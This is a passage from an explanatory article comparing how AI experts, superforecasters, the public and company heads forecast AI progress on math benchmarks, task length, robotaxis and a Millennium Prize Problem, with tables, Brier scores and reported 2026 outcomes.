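| Best FrontierMath score by 2030 | 75% | Similar to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time, by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, 2027 | 7% | 2% | 5% | Not yet known |
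| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% | Not yet known |

On FrontierMath, experts and superforecasters were closer than the public, but all three were too slow by years. The result comes from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. One mathematician on the panel was "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math", so knowing the subject of the test was no protection. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

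The question about task length is based on measurements by METR, which rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute asked it between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the record was an hour and a half. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were only six minutes apart, so this question will show little difference in their accuracy even if AI far exceeds both forecasts.

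Experts' median forecast for AI's 2026 score on a hard programming test was 14%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model scored 33%, the experts' median forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed in December 2025. The size of the miss needs careful interpretation because, as a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 problems. The model solved five, while a score of 14% means about two.

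Todd, a member of the panel, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. He suggests that when these company heads predict something within six months, it should be expected in six to 18 months.

This ranking fits the results of the Persuasion Tournament, but the panel's figures support it less clearly, because superforecasters matched the experts on FrontierMath and were slightly ahead on task length. Todd also has an interest in the conclusion, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many people accused him of believing company hype. He does report his own misses, including a forecast of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026.

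AI also progressed unusually fast in this period, so anyone who leaned towards fast progress would score well. Even the AI 2027 scenario, one of the most aggressive forecasts, was too low on revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Company heads may have known more than others, or they may have been making their usual optimistic forecasts in an unusually good year. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis in 2020 would still have been wrong after Todd's correction.

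The AI experts' median forecast for driverless cars in 2027 is more than three times the superforecasters', and the outcome should help show whether the experts are better informed or too optimistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster expects the technology to spread widely eventually, but thinks city-by-city regulation will keep it below 7% in 2027. If he is right, the AI experts will have overestimated a technology in their own field, much as the climate experts did.

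The experts don't always expect more progress than the superforecasters, though. The median expert predicted that drugs discovered with AI will make up 25% of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the median superforecaster predicted 45%. Superforecasters also changed their minds more than experts between mid-2025 and spring 2026. By spring 2026 they expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks in 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. The 2022 tournament's lesson that superforecasters are too cautious about AI was outdated by then.

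### A Millennium Prize Problem

In August and September 2025, the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the forecasts of 277 experts.

| Date | Lower quarter of experts, at most | Median expert | Upper quarter of experts, at least |
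|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| By 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| By 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% |

AI helped solve major open problems in mathematics much sooner than most of the forecasters expected. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer code and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day using several proof-checking programs.

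For the 2027 date, the median expert's forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81. An expert who gave 3% gets 0.94, and one who gave 20% gets 0.64. Only a tenth of the experts gave about 45% or more, so roughly nine in ten would have scored better by answering 50%.

According to LEAP, every category of expert, the superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar probabilities for all three dates. No group therefore had a visible advantage on this question, although experts did have one over the public on FrontierMath. The useful differences were between individuals, and job titles did not show whose forecasts to believe.

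Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at the leading AI conferences gave an even later median date, about 2054, for AI to solve a problem of this kind. Members of the public on LEAP's panel expected it sooner. The difference probably reflects timing more than judgment, because the public answered eight or nine months later, after AI had reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad.

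The panellists' reasons show how much some of them relied on other people's standing. Those with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. One expert with a low forecast cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of them. Both men had excellent credentials for the question. The head of Google DeepMind was nearly right about the date, but a rival company released the solution.

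Todd gives a similar example. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such progress in mathematics, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In both cases a technology executive was more accurate than an academic. But these are two memorable disputes about the same breakthrough, and executives who expect fast progress everywhere were bound to be right in some areas.

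Some of the sceptics could still score better officially. Many panellists with low forecasts noted that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and they thought this made 2027 and even 2030 almost impossible. If the question requires a prize, someone who gave 3% for that reason will score better for 2027 than someone who gave a higher probability, even though AI had already produced the proof.
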